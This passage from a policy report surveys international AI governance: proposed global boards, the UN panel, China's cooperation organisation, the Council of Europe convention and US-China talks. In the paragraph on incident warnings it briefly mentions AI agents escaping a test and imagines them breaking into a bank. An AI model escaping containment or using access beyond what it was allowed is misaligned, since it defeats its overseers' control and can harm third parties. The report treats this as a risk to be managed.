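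Carney compared Canada's proposed technology board to the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders set up in 2009 after the banking crisis, but the Canadian proposal is more ambitious. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the new board would evaluate models before release (BNN Bloomberg). The Financial Stability Board coordinates standards that national regulators then write into their own rules. It does not examine individual banks and has no power to enforce the standards. China is a member, so a technology board on the same pattern could include both China and the United States. Unlike the Financial Stability Board, however, it would need access to private companies' most closely guarded products.

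In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, the resolution that created the UN panel and Dialogue. When the Assembly appointed the panel's experts six months later, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegation considered the panel an overreach of the UN's role. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had already told the Security Council that his government rejects "centralized control and global governance of AI". Neither UN body has such control. The panel does roughly the same work as the review led by Yoshua Bengio, and every country has a say in choosing the panel's experts. The American worry makes more sense as a prediction that scientific findings would become the basis for binding rules.

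China supports a central role for the UN but is also building its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. It appeals to poorer countries because it promises help with skills and infrastructure, which the G7's code does not offer. It has 29 signatories, compared with 69 countries in the Hiroshima Friends Group, which requires much less to join. Because China hosts and largely inspired the organisation, it may reflect Chinese priorities, a concern similar to Mensch's about American ones.

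The Council of Europe convention is the only entry in the table that could already create binding duties about AI and rights. Its parties must ensure that AI is compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But governments can choose how to apply this to private companies, and the convention does not cover national security activities. The US signed it under Joe Biden, but that commits the country to little unless it ratifies. For frontier models, the convention adds almost nothing to the EU AI Act, though it could matter in countries with no AI law.

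Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government to pursue an international convention in 2027. Britain will chair the G20 that year, so its ministers would meet counterparts from both the United States and China. But a convention that both countries would sign in 2027 would probably require less of companies than California already does.

### Talks between the United States and China

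American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the most concrete understanding the two countries have reached on AI, and it was easy to agree on because neither government wanted to hand over that decision.

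Perry World House describes a shift in diplomacy under the second Trump administration, from seeking common standards and commitments from companies around the world to spreading American technology. The reported exchange over distillation in July 2026 was more about commercial advantage than safety. Even so, the G7 countries and their partners held a videoconference with China on 11 June about economic imbalances, which Macron said was the first such meeting in over 20 years. The same group could presumably discuss AI risks with China too, such as escaped AI agents.

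An agreement between the United States and China to warn each other quickly about accidents involving AI agents would be a reasonable start. If an American company's agents got out of a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into a Chinese bank, Chinese officials might mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack and respond in kind. Warnings would reveal no model weights or training methods, and both governments would benefit. Each would still have to believe the other's explanation, so it would help to set up a channel for warnings before an accident happens.

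### Where positions have moved

The Trump administration has moved somewhat closer to other governments on incidents and testing. Its AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents (The Straits Times). In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they do not leave the US far behind China (Reuters, November 2026, "Trump says AI risks can be managed..."). But two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026, "Trump warns against robust regulations..."). So far the administration has moved towards getting the government more information, but has shown little sign of supporting a law like Europe's.

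The financial part of the Evian statement has also led to plans for tabletop exercises, in which officials practise their response to an imagined AI crisis. After G7 finance ministers met in Bangkok on 15 October, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the group would hold the exercises, but they have not announced a date (EconoTimes, *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks*, 2026). G7 leaders agreed even more easily on protecting children online. Their Evian statement on the subject covered chatbots and AI-generated abuse material, though they remained divided over banning children from social media (Bertuzzi, Liboreiro and Vakulina, *Six takeaways from the G7 summit in Évian*, 2026).

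New evidence can change governments' minds on these subjects, because no government gains from hacked banks or abused children. Better tests of what a model can do would not settle the disputes over access and chips. A firm guarantee of access would protect America's allies, but it would also remove the power that the Commerce Department used on 12 June, which is most valuable in the same emergencies for which the allies want a guarantee. China is unlikely to accept limits on training while the United States restricts its supply of chips, and the US government is unlikely to lift those restrictions while it regards Chinese AI as a threat.
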